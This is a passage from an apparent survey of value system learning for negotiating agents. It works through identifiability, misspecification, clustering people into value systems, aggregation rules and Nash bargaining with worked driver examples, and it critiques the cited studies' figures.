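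Value system learning makes several such assumptions. Weights cannot be negative, which rules out the explanation that Marta is trying to waste time and fuel but failing. The judges' comparisons on each value also add information that her behaviour doesn't contain. But Marta may still be taking the highway only out of habit, in which case her agent might demand compensation for a change of route that she wouldn't mind.

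### A wrong model of the driver

If the learner's model of how people choose is wrong, the set of value systems it infers from behaviour may exclude the right one, which ambiguity alone would not cause. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat such errors as a separate problem from ambiguity and consider them impossible to eliminate, except perhaps in very narrow domains, because a complete model of how preferences lead to behaviour would require answers to many of the main questions of psychology.

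For example, most algorithms assume that people discount the future at a constant rate, but behavioural research suggests that people are most impatient about the near future. Even a simple mistake about discounting can distort the inferred weights. Suppose a driver has Marta's weights but counts the second stretch of each route at only 80%. The city route then scores −4.96 and the highway −5.00, so she drives through the city. An algorithm that assumes no discounting infers that *w* is above 0.727, although her actual *w* is 0.667. More trips of this kind would increase the algorithm's confidence in the wrong range.

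The learner may also be wrong about which options a person considered. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman and colleagues in which this mistake was sometimes catastrophic. The ring road from an earlier example scores better than the highway on efficiency (−1.9 against −2.1), and both score −1.2 on sustainability. If Marta has never heard of the ring road, she may take the highway. An algorithm that assumes she knew about both can fit this choice only by giving time a weight of zero, and her agent would then accept any delay to save even a little fuel.

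Skalse and Abate report that in experiments by Chan and colleagues, wrong models led to large errors in the inferred reward, but making the models more accurate could reduce these errors. A list of the roads Marta knows might help a negotiating agent more than another hundred recorded trips.

### Several environments and several people

Watching someone in different circumstances resolves some of the ambiguity. Cao and colleagues' formula has free numbers because a learner can't tell whether a person likes a step itself or what it leads to. Suppose roadworks connect the highway's access road to the city centre for a week. With her real rewards, Marta gets −5.6 by the usual approach road and −6.6 by the access road, so she uses the approach road. With the shifted rewards from the earlier table, the access road would give −4.6 and she would use that. Her choice during the roadworks shows which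 of the two sets of rewards is hers.

Cao and colleagues prove this in general for noisy agents. If two such agents have the same reward but different discount factors or transition probabilities, their policies determine the reward up to an added constant, provided that these differ enough. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a condition for "enough" that a computer can check. A matrix built from both sets of transition probabilities and discount factors must have rank 2*n* − 1, where *n* is the number of states. In 100 random tests with 18 states, the rank was always 35, as required.

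The condition always fails if the state includes something, such as the weather, that the agent cannot influence and that changes independently of everything else. Marta's reward could be five points lower on every rainy day without affecting any of her choices, because she can't influence the weather. Rolland and colleagues prove that in such cases the reward cannot be identified from the behaviour of any number of experts.

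This failure is often harmless, since an agreement about routes doesn't change the weather. Rolland and colleagues observed four experts in a simulated grid under different wind patterns. They could not identify the reward, but they could compute the best policy for new wind patterns. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a proof that sufficiently different environments can guarantee transfer even when the reward is not fully identified.

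Another experiment by Rolland and colleagues resembles value system identification more closely. In a simulated firm with 400 states, the general reward was not identifiable, because the rank was 552 instead of the required 799. They then assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known features: sales, existing capital and investment. With this assumption, two environments were enough to recover all three weights exactly. A known grounding helps in the same way.

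These theorems require all the experts to share one reward, which Marta and Piet do not. Pooling their trips would produce a reward that neither of them holds. The experts therefore have to be people with the same values, or one person in changing circumstances, as Rolland and colleagues suggest. Road closures or a new car would give Marta's agent useful variety, as long as her weights stayed the same.

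Skalse and colleagues prove that two types of data together leave less ambiguity than either does alone if each rules out some rewards that the other allows. They add that most types have similar ambiguities within a single environment, so a second environment may be more useful than a second type of data.

### How many comparisons it takes

When the weights are identifiable, the learner still needs enough data to find them. Cherukuri and Lala (2025), in *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences*, claim that with *d* values, the necessary number of noisy comparisons is at most proportional to

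*d* log(1/δ) / ε²,

where ε is the acceptable error and δ is the acceptable risk of exceeding it. They also claim that every method needs at least a number proportional to *d*/ε² in the worst case. Twice as many values would therefore require twice as many comparisons, and halving the error would require four times as many.

The proof of the first claim has a gap. To find the weights to within ε, the proof needs to estimate the average loss to within about ε². By the paper's own bound, this takes a number of comparisons proportional to 1/ε⁴, so halving the error would require sixteen times as many. The claimed rate is still plausible because it is the usual rate for logistic regression, the method the paper uses, when its assumptions hold.

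Those assumptions are demanding. People must combine values linearly and make mistakes according to the Bradley–Terry formula, and the comparisons must vary in every direction. Comparing only roads with equal privacy scores would violate the last condition. Cherukuri and Lala acknowledge that real comparisons may be too similar and that real preferences may be non-linear or lexicographic.

Cherukuri and Lala tested their method on a simulated thermostat that balances energy efficiency against comfort. The true weights were 0.3 for energy efficiency and 0.7 for comfort, and the average estimates were 0.232 and 0.768. They describe this as high fidelity. But a thermostat with the estimated weights would give up 3.3 units of energy efficiency for one unit of comfort, while its owner would give up only 2.3. The method's total error in the weights was 0.136, barely lower than the 0.139 for plain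 logistic regression.

### Choices and the reasons people give

All of these results assume that choices come from values. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2024) compared people's choices with their stated reasons. In spring 2020, 1,376 people took part in an online consultation on energy policy in the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân, each dividing 100 points among six policy options. Of these, 876 also explained at least one choice in writing, which produced 3,229 motivations.

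Four annotators had already labelled the values in these texts. The researchers used the five most common ones: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation, and self-determination. They then ranked the values for each person in five ways:

- **Choices only.** A value gets all the points that the person gave to options for which it is relevant. It counts as relevant to an option if at least 20 motivations in the whole survey connect the two.
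- **Motivations only.** A value gets one point for each of the person's motivations that mentions it.
- **Tie-breaking.** The ranking comes from the choices, and the motivations decide between tied values.
- **Motivations over choices.** If the motivation for an option mentions a low-ranked value, the option's points no longer count towards higher-ranked values that the motivation leaves out.
- **Motivations against each other.** A similar correction applies when the motivations for two options imply opposite rankings.

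They also tried the last three methods in sequence. Suppose a resident gives 70 points to letting inhabitants organise their own energy and 30 to leaving things to the market. The resident gives a motivation only for the first option, which is that people should decide for themselves.

| | Choices only | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-effectiveness | 100 | 30 |
| Leadership | 100 | 30 |
| Cooperation | 100 | 30 |
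| Nature and landscape | 70 | 70 |
| Self-determination | 70 | 70 |

The correction removes the 70 points from the three values that ranked above self-determination. Tie-breaking then puts self-determination first, because the resident mentioned it and did not mention nature. That first place is sensible, but it is odd that nature comes second when the resident never mentioned it. Nature keeps its points only because it was tied with self-determination and not ranked above it.

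To test the methods, two evaluators read participants' choices and motivations and judged which of two values mattered more to each person. They made 1,047 comparisons, and 766 remained after the researchers removed the "I do not know" answers. Both evaluators judged the same pair in 269 cases and agreed in only 122 (45%). On those 122, the combined method matched their judgement 2.64 times as often as the method that used choices alone.

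That comparison makes the combined method look better than it should. Cost-effectiveness was relevant to all six options, so the choices-only method ranked it first or joint first for everyone, however they divided their points. Counting mentions in the motivations did almost as well as the combined method. The evaluators had also read the same motivations, so a good match shows that the program interprets the texts as they do, but not that either interpretation is right about the participants. Liscio and colleagues agree that asking the participants themselves would be the best test.

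The second part of the study was a disambiguation strategy for deciding whom to ask when choices and motivations conflict. A language model predicted the values in each motivation, and the strategy selected the people whose two rankings, one from choices and one from motivations, differed most. The simulation used existing labels in place of these people's answers and trained the model on them before the next round.

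The strategy did no better overall than choosing participants at random or choosing the texts the model was least certain about. All three approached the best achievable accuracy after using about 30% of the motivations. One reason may be that the strategy favoured people who had written very little. Their motivations left most values tied, which made the two rankings look far apart even without a real conflict.

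### Professed values and action

People often fail to act on values they profess, which researchers call the value–action gap. Liscio and colleagues mention it as one possible cause of the conflicts they found, along with labelling errors and different assumptions about which values support an option.

The two rankings differed a lot. On average, leadership came last by choices and first by motivations. The typical distance between a person's two rankings was 8 on a scale that goes up to 20, equivalent to reversing the order of four of the ten pairs of values. But some of this distance comes from ties and from the way the researchers decided which values were relevant. Dividing points in a survey is also not much of an action, since it requires no sacrifice from the participant. The study therefore compares two kinds of statement and does not measure the gap between the values people profess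 and what they do.

An agent will still encounter that gap. Suppose Piet tells his agent that time and fuel matter equally to him, so *w* = 0.5, but he drives through the city every day, which implies that *w* is above 0.727. His agent should argue for the city route if he is exaggerating his concern for fuel, but for the highway if he drives through the city out of a habit he would like to change.

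Liscio and colleagues would give priority to Piet's explanation. They follow the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who holds that valuing something includes treating it as a reason when deliberating. On this view, a value that influenced a choice should appear in the person's motivation. This is less convincing if Haidt is right that people usually judge by intuition, because the motivation may be a justification they thought of afterwards. Liscio and colleagues set Haidt's account aside because they study deliberation in public decisions, not individual moral judgement. But a driver's daily choice of route probably involves much less deliberation than a written answer about energy policy, so giving priority to motivations may not be justified in Piet's case.

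### Values as reasons

A more fundamental objection is that even an accurate ranking of options cannot represent values. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, argue that preferences mix values with impulses, addictions and social pressure. Someone who puts a career before relationships out of ambition makes the same choices as someone who does so because others expect it. A ranking also cannot represent reasons, such as that a person values honesty because it makes trust possible, or wants to stay healthy to be there for their children. Without reasons, disagreements about values look like differences in taste, which leaves people nothing to discuss.

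Economists and philosophers have proposed several repairs, including ignoring choices that people make under distorting conditions such as addiction, using "laundered" preferences that are corrected for bias, and asking which preferences people would prefer to have. Edelman and colleagues reply that each repair depends on a judgement that can't be derived from the preferences, such as which conditions count as distorting. Armstrong and Mindermann reached a similar conclusion from the mathematics of planners. Edelman and colleagues want to replace rankings with "thick models of value", which would represent what a value is and how it justifies a choice, but they concede that these are still mostly theoretical.

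The objection only partly applies to value system learning, because its weights refer to named values and not to whatever happened to drive a choice. But Marta's agent still can't report why she wants to save fuel, and whether an offer is good may depend on that reason.

Suppose Piet offers to pay for all of Marta's fuel if she agrees to the city route. If she saves fuel to save money, her agent should accept, because the city route is faster. If she saves fuel to reduce exhaust fumes, the payment doesn't address her concern and the agent should refuse. The agent could represent this difference by splitting sustainability into fuel costs and emissions. But costs and emissions rose and fell together on all her past trips, so the agent would have to ask her to learn which one matters to her.

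## Groups of people with different value systems

A platform that serves many principals needs weights for each of them, even those who have made only a few trips. Fitting one set of weights to everyone would make the most of scarce data, but those weights may not match any one person's values. Suppose Sven and Noor join Marta and Piet. Sven weights sustainability twice as heavily as efficiency, and Noor weights it four times as heavily.

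| | Efficiency to sustainability | Roads from best to worst |
|---|---|---|
| Marta | 2 to 1 | Highway, city, country |
| Piet | 4 to 1 | City, highway, country |
| Sven | 1 to 2 | Country, highway, city |
| Noor | 1 to 4 | Country, highway, city |
| Average | 1 to 1 | Highway, country, city |

The last row averages the four people's weights after scaling each pair to sum to 1. If all four have to travel together, the average gives a sensible answer, because the highway is everyone's first or second choice. But none of them ranks the routes in that order. An agent that used this ranking for Piet would give up the city route without asking for anything in return. If the highway then closed, the agent would send him down the country road, which he likes least.

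Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues describe a society by a grounding that everybody shares, a small number of value systems built on that grounding, and an assignment of each person to one of them. A society can have as few as one value system or as many as it has people.

### Measuring how well the groups fit

Coherence measures how well the shared grounding matches what people think the values mean. Each person compares options on one value at a time, and coherence is the share of these comparisons that the grounding reproduces, averaged over people and then over values. Suppose all four drivers agree about travel times, but Piet considers the country road less sustainable than the highway because of the noise in the villages. The grounding then reproduces every comparison except one of Piet's three on sustainability, so its coherence is 92% on sustainability, 100% on efficiency and 96% overall.

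Representativeness measures how well the value systems match people's overall preferences:

representativeness = 1 − average over people of *d*ⱼ,

where *d*ⱼ is the share of person *j*'s choices that the value system assigned to *j* gets wrong. Each driver's ranking of three roads contains three choices. The averaged weights reproduce two of the three for Marta, Sven and Noor but only one for Piet, so their representativeness is 58%. No other single set of weights does better.

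Conciseness measures how different the value systems are. It is the share of choices on which the two most similar value systems disagree, so it is zero if any two groups would always choose the same way.

| Groups | Representativeness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|
| All four together | 58% | Not defined |
| Marta and Piet, Sven and Noor | 92% | 0.67 or 1 |
| Marta, Piet, Sven and Noor together | 100% | 0.33 |
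| Everyone alone | 100% | 0 |

With two groups, conciseness depends on whether Marta's or Piet's ranking represents the pair. Representativeness is the same either way, because each ranking contradicts one of their six answers. But Piet's ranking is the exact reverse of Sven and Noor's, while Marta's agrees with theirs in placing the highway above the city.

### Two levels of optimisation

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues combine the measures into one problem with two levels. Choose the weights, the number of groups and the assignment to maximise

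conciseness / (1 − representativeness),

using only groundings with the highest possible coherence. The ratio adapts the Dunn index, a standard measure of how compact and well separated clusters are.

In the example with two groups, the ratio is 8 if Marta's ranking is used to describe both her and Piet, and 12 if Piet's is used. The higher ratio favours Piet's ranking, although both rankings fit the pair equally well. Rewarding separation therefore makes groups look more opposed than their members are. With three groups there are no errors left, so the ratio is infinite and that solution scores highest. Real choices are too inconsistent to be described without errors.

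Learning the grounding first and the weights afterwards works with precisely graded comparisons, which fix how far apart the options are. It can fail here because people only say which option is better or that they are equal. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues give a counterexample, which can be illustrated with roads. A fast road scores (1, 0) on efficiency and sustainability, and a green road scores (0, 1). A third road lies between them on both values, so judges' comparisons fit scores of both (0.3, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7). Suppose a driver prefers the fast road to the green one and likes the third least. If the third road scores (0.3, 0.3), weights of 0.6 and 0.4 reproduce this ranking, but if it scores (0.3, 0.7), no weights can, because its total is then a weighted average of the other two roads' totals and always lies between them. An algorithm that fixed the scores at (0.3, 0.7) before looking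 at the driver's choices could never reproduce her ranking.

The algorithm therefore adjusts the grounding and the weights together. It alternates between two steps:

1. It assigns each person to the value system that gets the fewest of their choices wrong.
2. It refits the weights of each group and the shared grounding by gradient descent, with an extra term that pushes the most similar groups apart.

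Suppose the method starts with two value systems for the four drivers, one that gives efficiency a weight of 0.65 and another that gives it 0.5. Marta and Piet fit the first better, and Sven and Noor fit the second better. Refitting then lowers the second system's efficiency weight until that system ranks the country road first, which raises representativeness from 75% to 92%. No driver changes group in the next assignment, so the grouping is stable.

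To keep the grounding first in priority, the algorithm adds a penalty for every value whose comparisons the grounding gets wrong. Whenever coherence on a value falls below the best level reached so far, the penalty for that value increases, until better predictions of people's choices can no longer pay for a distorted meaning. (The formula for the combined loss has a minus sign in front of the penalty, which would reward errors, but the pseudocode of the 2026 version adds it.)

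This alternation can get stuck in a mediocre grouping, so an outer loop keeps several candidate solutions in memory. It picks one, sometimes adds or removes a group and shifts the parameters at random, and then runs the two steps again. Even so, the algorithm doesn't find the right number of groups by itself. Each person moves to whichever value system fits best, regardless of conciseness, so in the experiment with real travellers the algorithm used every group the settings allowed.

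### Three groups of train travellers

That experiment used the 388 Swiss train travellers and their 3,492 choices, nine each, with the researchers' own rules defining time efficiency, cost efficiency and comfort. One value system for everybody reproduced 80.7% of the choices. Two reached 81.5% and three reached 84.5%. The ratio in the formal problem was highest for two groups, but Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues preferred three because two hardly improved on one. These are the three groups, averaged over ten runs:

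| | Comfort group | Time group | Cost group |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 262 | 88 | 38 |
| Weight on time | 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| Weight on cost | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.89 |
| Weight on comfort | 0.92 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| Choices reproduced | 86.5% | 79.7% | 81.6% |
| On business | 6% | 23% | 3% |
| Shopping | 9% | 3% | 16% |

Conciseness was 0.429, so even the two most similar value systems disagreed on about 43% of the choices.

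The last two rows are the most interesting evidence in the study because the algorithm had no data on why people were travelling. Business travellers were about two and a half times as common in the time group as in the whole sample, and shoppers were about twice as common in the cost group. People in the cost group also had lower incomes and less access to a car. The business link is more reliable, since more than half of all business travellers, about 20 people, were in the time group. The shopping link is based on about six people, and most shoppers were in the comfort group.

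Neither link shows that the groups differ in their personal values. Each traveller had one recorded purpose for all nine choices, so the data cannot show whether someone always puts time first or does so only when an employer is paying. In the second case, an agent that assigned a business traveller to the time group would overpay for speed on that person's holidays.

The gain from having three groups is also small, from 7.3 correct out of nine per traveller to 7.6. Some gain would appear even if people differed only by chance, because the algorithm uses the same nine choices to pick each person's group and to measure the fit. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues do not describe any test on choices left out of the fitting.

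They did run several comparisons that show how much predictive accuracy the named values cost:

| Model | Choices reproduced | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| One score for everybody, with no values | 96.4% | About 50% or less |
| One value system, grounding not prioritised | 89.5% | 64% on time, 90% on cost, 95% on comfort |
| Three value systems | 84.5% | 100% |
| One value system | 80.7% | 100% |
| One value system, grounding learned first | 75.0% | 100% |

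The top row casts doubt on the idea that one value system fails because people differ. A single unlabelled score, identical for all 388 travellers, reproduced far more choices than three value systems did. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues conclude that people's preferences are more complex than a weighted sum of simple values. Memorisation may partly explain the result, since networks of the size they describe have about 2,700 adjustable parameters, nearly as many as there are choices. Without a test on new choices, nobody can tell how close the score would come to 96.4% on them.

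The bottom two rows relate to the problem with comfort, which received almost all the weight in the single value system. Even with three groups, two thirds of the travellers were placed in a group that seems to care about almost nothing but comfort. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues take the rise from 75.0% to 80.7% as evidence that the grounding and the weights should be learned together. But part of that rise may be because the network could set the sizes of the gaps and score the 28% of cases in which the rules did not determine which route was more comfortable. Coherence stays at 100% because it counts only the cases that the rules determine.

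A weight of 0.92 on "comfort" may therefore partly measure other reasons people had for choosing a route. If an agent told one of these travellers that it had paid extra for comfort, the traveller might not recognise that as their own preference.

### Asking people during learning

The 2026 version extends the method to step-by-step decisions, where the options are trajectories and each group also needs a policy. A policy that maximises a learned reward may reach situations unlike any that people have compared, so Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues ask for more comparisons while the policy is still learning.

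The SVSL-P algorithm starts from a fixed set of comparisons and fits groups to them until coherence and representativeness both reach 85%. A software agent then explores the environment, using one group's current weights at each step. At regular intervals, the algorithm picks pairs of trajectories from this experience and shows them to randomly selected people. Each person says which trajectory is better overall and which is better on each value. The algorithm uses these answers to update the grounding, the weights and the groups, recalculates the rewards for past experience, and continues to train a single policy that takes the weights as an input. After training, entering a group's weights gives that group's policy.

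The rival method, PbMORL (Mu, Luan and Jia, 2024), also requires comparisons during learning. However, it may require people to judge what someone with any given weights would prefer, such as someone who cares 30% about professionalism and 70% about proximity. Few people could do that reliably. With SVSL-P, people answer questions only about their own preferences and their own understanding of each value.

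All the people in the tests were simulated. The Firefighters environment had 15 of them with five different value systems. The other environment was the simulated car that Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues used, with 28 people and 14 value systems. The table shows representativeness on comparisons that the researchers had kept out of the initial data:

| | Firefighters | Car |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed comparisons only | 91.5% | 77.1% |
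| PbMORL | 92.2% | 89.0% |
| SVSL-P | 96.8% | 90.8% |

SVSL-P's advantage over PbMORL is clear in Firefighters but less clear in the car environment, where it is 1.8 points and each method's results had a standard deviation of 1.3 points over ten runs. PbMORL was also not built to find groups, so the researchers gave it a list of evenly spaced weights and assigned each person to the best match. SVSL-P learned the meanings of the values better, with 88% coherence on safety against PbMORL's 75%, but it still got about a quarter of the comparisons on comfort wrong.

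The top row of the table shows that the number of comparisons a learned value system reproduces is an unreliable measure of its quality. In Firefighters, learning from fixed comparisons alone came within a point of PbMORL on this measure, yet a policy trained on the resulting rewards could fall 46.7 points short of the best one for some value system in the society. The best policies score only about 5 to 8 points on each value and no step can score below −1, so a policy that falls this far short must waste most of a 50-step run. The corresponding loss was 0.17 for SVSL-P and 1.24 for PbMORL. The fixed comparisons covered the behaviour people had already shown but not the strange behaviour that a faulty reward encourages.

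SVSL-P found four or five groups of firefighters, close to the true five, while PbMORL usually found two. Among the car's 28 passengers, SVSL-P found four to six groups instead of 14. This shortfall is less serious because neighbouring value systems often lead to the same preferences. The researchers also changed the ratio they optimise so that representativeness matters more than conciseness, and as a result the most similar groups disagreed on only about 5% of comparisons in both environments.

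The method requires too many judgements to be used on people as it stands. In Firefighters, the algorithm queried 11 people on 300 pairs of trajectories each, every 500 steps for 200,000 steps. That makes 1.32 million judgements, or an average of 88,000 for each of the 15 people. At one minute per pair, each person would need almost 1,500 hours. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues list reducing these queries among the requirements for real applications.

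### Merging value systems into one

Separate groups are little help when a decision binds everybody. A municipality has to adopt one energy policy, and four people in one car have to take one road. Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues (2024), in *Aggregating value systems for decision support*, compute a single consensus for such cases, using a method whose first version appeared in *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment* (Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues, 2022). If *x*ᵢ is person *i*'s weight on a value and *c*ᵢ is that person's influence, the consensus is the number *x* that minimises

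(Σᵢ *c*ᵢ |*x*ᵢ − *x*|ᵖ)^(1/*p*).

When there are several values, the sum runs over all of them. The parameter *p* determines how much large disagreements count. At *p* = 1, the formula minimises total disagreement, which the researchers equate with maximising total utility. As *p* grows, the largest disagreement dominates, and at infinity it is the only one that counts. The researchers consider this the fairest setting because it does the most for whoever is furthest from the consensus.

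Take a group of nine drivers in which eight have Piet's weight of 0.8 on efficiency and the ninth is Noor, with 0.2. Everyone has equal influence, and the choice is between the city and the highway:

| *p* | Merged weight on efficiency | Road |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | City |
| 2 | 0.733 | City |
| 3 | 0.643 | Highway |
| Infinity | 0.500 | Highway |

Noor has no effect on the result when *p* = 1, but when *p* is infinite she counts as much as the other eight people together, and all eight get a road they like less than they would at *p* = 1.

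The leading value changes at the same point in a real example. Lera-Leri and colleagues merged the value systems of 34 European countries. Each country's weight on religiosity was the share of its people who consider religion important, and the remainder was its weight on permissiveness. With influence proportional to population, the consensus weight on religiosity is 0.444 at *p* = 1, 0.495 at *p* = 2 and 0.521 at *p* = 3, so religiosity overtakes permissiveness between *p* = 2 and *p* = 3. At *p* = ∞ it is 0.58, the midpoint between the highest weight, Georgia's 0.94, and the lowest, Czechia's 0.22. Population then has no effect, and the other 32 countries could take any weights between those two without changing the result.

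Calling this the fairest outcome is therefore debatable, since it protects the most extreme position even if few people hold it. Lera-Leri and colleagues leave the choice of *p* to the decision maker and suggest plotting how far each consensus lies from the two ends. The plot shows the effect of choosing a given *p*, but someone still has to justify that choice to the people it disadvantages.

The method can also produce a consensus that ranks all values equally, which a municipality could not use to choose a policy. The researchers applied it to 795 participants in the Dutch consultation on energy policy, ranking five values from 1 to 5. At infinity, every value gets rank 3, because for each value some participants put it first and others put it last.

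Merging value systems can hide their diversity even when the consensus looks reasonable. In a simulated budgeting exercise with language-model agents, *Beyond Alignment* (2026) found that a group with less diverse values concentrated its approvals on a few public priorities.

### When people disagree about meanings

Lera-Leri and colleagues merge people's views of what values mean as well as how much they matter. In the Dutch data, each participant has a table that marks with a 1 or a 0 whether a value is relevant to a policy option. 45.2% of participants make the most common link, which is between leadership and the option in which the municipality takes charge. At *p* = 1 the majority decides each entry, and no link has a majority, so the merged table is all zeros. At *p* = ∞ every entry is 0.5. Only the plain average, at *p* = 2, preserves the information, because it records the share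 of participants who make each link, but it doesn't resolve their disagreement.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues avoid this by assuming that people nearly agree on meanings, though they accept that the assumption may fail in multicultural societies. Lera-Leri and colleagues give the example of funerals, where wearing black shows respect in Western cultures, while Asian cultures favour white.

Suppose a platform for arranging funerals learns its grounding from Western judges, and a woman who regards white as respectful always chooses it, even though it costs slightly more than black. Black scores better on both respect and cost, so no non-negative weights can explain her choices. If white were slightly cheaper, the result would be worse, because the algorithm would find a wrong explanation. It would infer that she cares about money and hardly at all about respect, and her agent would give up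 what matters most to her for small savings.

If half the judges came from each culture, any grounding would get at least half of their comparisons between black and white wrong. Low coherence is therefore a useful warning if the comparisons come from the people concerned. In the train study, the researchers' rules generated everybody's comparisons, and in the simulations everybody had the same true grounding, so neither experiment could have revealed a disagreement about meanings.

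Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues (2026) do not assume a shared grounding in *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*. Each person has their own scores for how well each option serves each value, their own weights, and limits on how much they will change either. In their example, four friends choose between a private car and car sharing. One friend gives the private car 7 out of 7 for safety and another gives it 1, so averaging the two would produce a score that neither believes.

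Their method forms groups without a central server. Each person's software agent keeps a working copy of that person's scores and weights. In every round, the agent moves this copy towards those of the agents it is linked to and also back towards the person's original scores and weights. Two agents stay linked only while the distance between their copies is below the smaller of their two limits. Agents that remain connected end up with a common value system, and anyone too far from everybody else stays alone.

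The more weight a person gives a value, the larger their penalty for accepting a different meaning of it. Two of the friends rate the private car 3 for safety, but one gives safety a weight of 0.6 and the other 0.3. The penalty for accepting a score of 4 is (1/0.4)² = 6.25 for the first friend and (1/0.7)² = 2.04 for the second. This seems right for someone who has thought hard about safety, but it also gives the people who care most about a value the most influence over its meaning, whether or not they know more about it.

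For 876 participants in the Dutch consultation, the method produced 45 groups with the tightest limits, then 8, 3 and 1 as the researchers loosened them. With eight groups, making the municipality a major energy provider was one group's favourite policy and another's last choice, a disagreement that a single consensus would have hidden. The European countries formed 11 groups, then 2, then 1.

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues report that people were much closer to their group's value system than to a single consensus. Grouping similar people almost always has that effect, and the researchers measured closeness with the same formula that their method maximises. They also based the limits on the distances between participants' value systems, without asking participants how far they would move. The number of groups therefore depends more on the researchers' settings than on participants' willingness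 to compromise.

Giving each group its own meanings for values would suit the two uHelp communities, which have different ideas of fairness, but their weights on fairness could no longer be compared. If two agents, one from each community, had to agree on who does which errands, they would have to compare specific arrangements and find one that each community considers fair in its own sense.

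## Using learned value systems in negotiation

Two agents can reach an agreement without merging their principals' value systems, as long as both principals prefer it to no agreement at all.

### Where an agent needs the value system

Many negotiating programs have three parts. A bidding strategy chooses which offers to make, an opponent model estimates what the other side wants, and an acceptance strategy decides when to agree. This division became standard with a 2014 design called BOA, according to *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (2026).

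The bidding strategy needs the principal's whole ranking of the options, not only the first choice. The acceptance strategy needs a walk-away point, which is the total the principal would get without a deal. The walk-away point can be hard to learn from behaviour, since people's past trips may include nothing that resembles a failed negotiation.

The opponent model needs an estimate of the other side's value system. The 2026 paper uses a language model to pick out hints about priorities from the conversation, and Bayesian inference to update the estimate with those hints as the talks go on. This method gave better estimates than using only numerical data or asking a language model directly.

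After the talks, the agent can use the value system to justify the result to its principal.

The main papers on value system learning do not test any of these uses. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues present their work as a contribution to agents that make agreements, but their experiments measure how well the learned value systems predict preferences and imitate behaviour, and involve no negotiation between agents. Good predictions may not lead to good deals, as a small example shows.

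### A bargain over three roads

Anna and Bram want to share a car. Anna gives efficiency a weight of 0.9 and sustainability 0.1, while Bram's weights are 0.3 and 0.7. They can take the city route, the highway or a river road that scores between the other two on both values. If they can't agree, each has to find another way to travel, which scores −2.05 on both values.

| | City | River road | Highway | No deal |
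|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | −1.80 | −1.90 | −2.10 | −2.05 |
| Sustainability | −2.00 | −1.70 | −1.20 | −2.05 |
| Anna's total | −1.82 | −1.88 | −2.01 | −2.05 |
| Bram's total | −1.94 | −1.76 | −1.47 | −2.05 |
| Anna's gain over no deal | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Bram's gain over no deal | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0 |
| Product of the gains | 0.025 | 0.049 | 0.023 | 0 |

Both prefer any of the roads to no deal, but they rank the roads in opposite orders. In 1950, the mathematician John Nash proposed that in such cases the two sides should choose the option with the highest product of gains, which here is the river road.

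The product goes up when one person's gain grows by a larger factor than the other's shrinks. Moving from the city to the river road multiplies Bram's gain by 2.6 and divides Anna's by only 1.4. Moving from the river road to the highway would double Bram's gain but divide Anna's by more than four.

Nash derived the rule from four conditions. The chosen option must be one that no other option improves on for one person without being worse for the other. People in identical positions must get identical results. Changing the scale on which a person's totals are measured must not change the choice, and neither must removing an option that would not have won. If the parties can also agree on mixtures of options, the product rule is the only one that meets all four conditions. Anna and Bram's best mixture would be to take the river road on 11 of every 13 trips and the highway on the other two,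 but this raises the product only from 0.049 to 0.050.

The condition about scale makes the rule suitable for learned value systems, because a person's behaviour often doesn't determine the overall scale of their totals. If an algorithm made all of Anna's totals ten times too large, every product would be ten times larger and the rule would still choose the river road. A rule that added the gains would choose the highway with the correct totals and the city with the inflated ones.

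Bargaining also gives a different result from merging the two value systems. Averaging the weights gives 0.6 for efficiency and 0.4 for sustainability, so the highway is chosen and Anna is left with almost nothing.

### What a wrong estimate costs

Now suppose an algorithm has learned weights of 0.7 and 0.3 for Anna, while Bram's are correct.

| | City | River road | Highway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna's estimated gain | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
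| Bram's gain | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.58 |
| Product | 0.021 | 0.061 | 0.128 |

The rule now picks the highway. Anna's true gain drops from 0.17 to 0.04, and Bram's doubles. The estimate correctly ranks efficiency first, but it reverses Anna's ranking of all three roads. Her agent would not detect the error and would tell her that it had secured her favourite road.

Even a smaller error of 0.06 would have made Anna lose three quarters of her gain, because the rule switches to the highway as soon as the estimated weight on efficiency falls below about 0.844. Any estimate between 0.85 and 1 would have done no harm. In Roadworld, the algorithm was off by more than 0.2 for one driver and still predicted 95% of that driver's preferences. An error of that size may therefore change the outcome of a negotiation even if it hardly affects the prediction score.

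The agent could even accept a deal that is worse than no deal. For a driver whose true weight on efficiency is 0.95, the highway scores slightly below the walk-away point. An agent that estimated the weight at 0.7 would still accept it. The agent could avoid this by checking each offer against all the weights that fit the driver's behaviour. If these ranged from 0.7 to 0.95, the river road would be a gain of at least 0.16, while the highway could be a loss.

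A fixed "efficiency first" rule picks the city. Anna then gets 0.23, which is more than she gets under the Nash rule with her correct weights, and Bram gets 0.11. A crude rule can therefore serve a principal better than a badly learned value system, but only if it favours what that principal cares about. If Bram's agent used the same rule, it would argue for the road he likes least.

The numbers are made up, so they can't show how often such errors occur. Judging from this example, a better test of the learning algorithms would be to let agents bargain with the learned weights and measure the result with the true ones.

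### Reasons to hide or distort a value system

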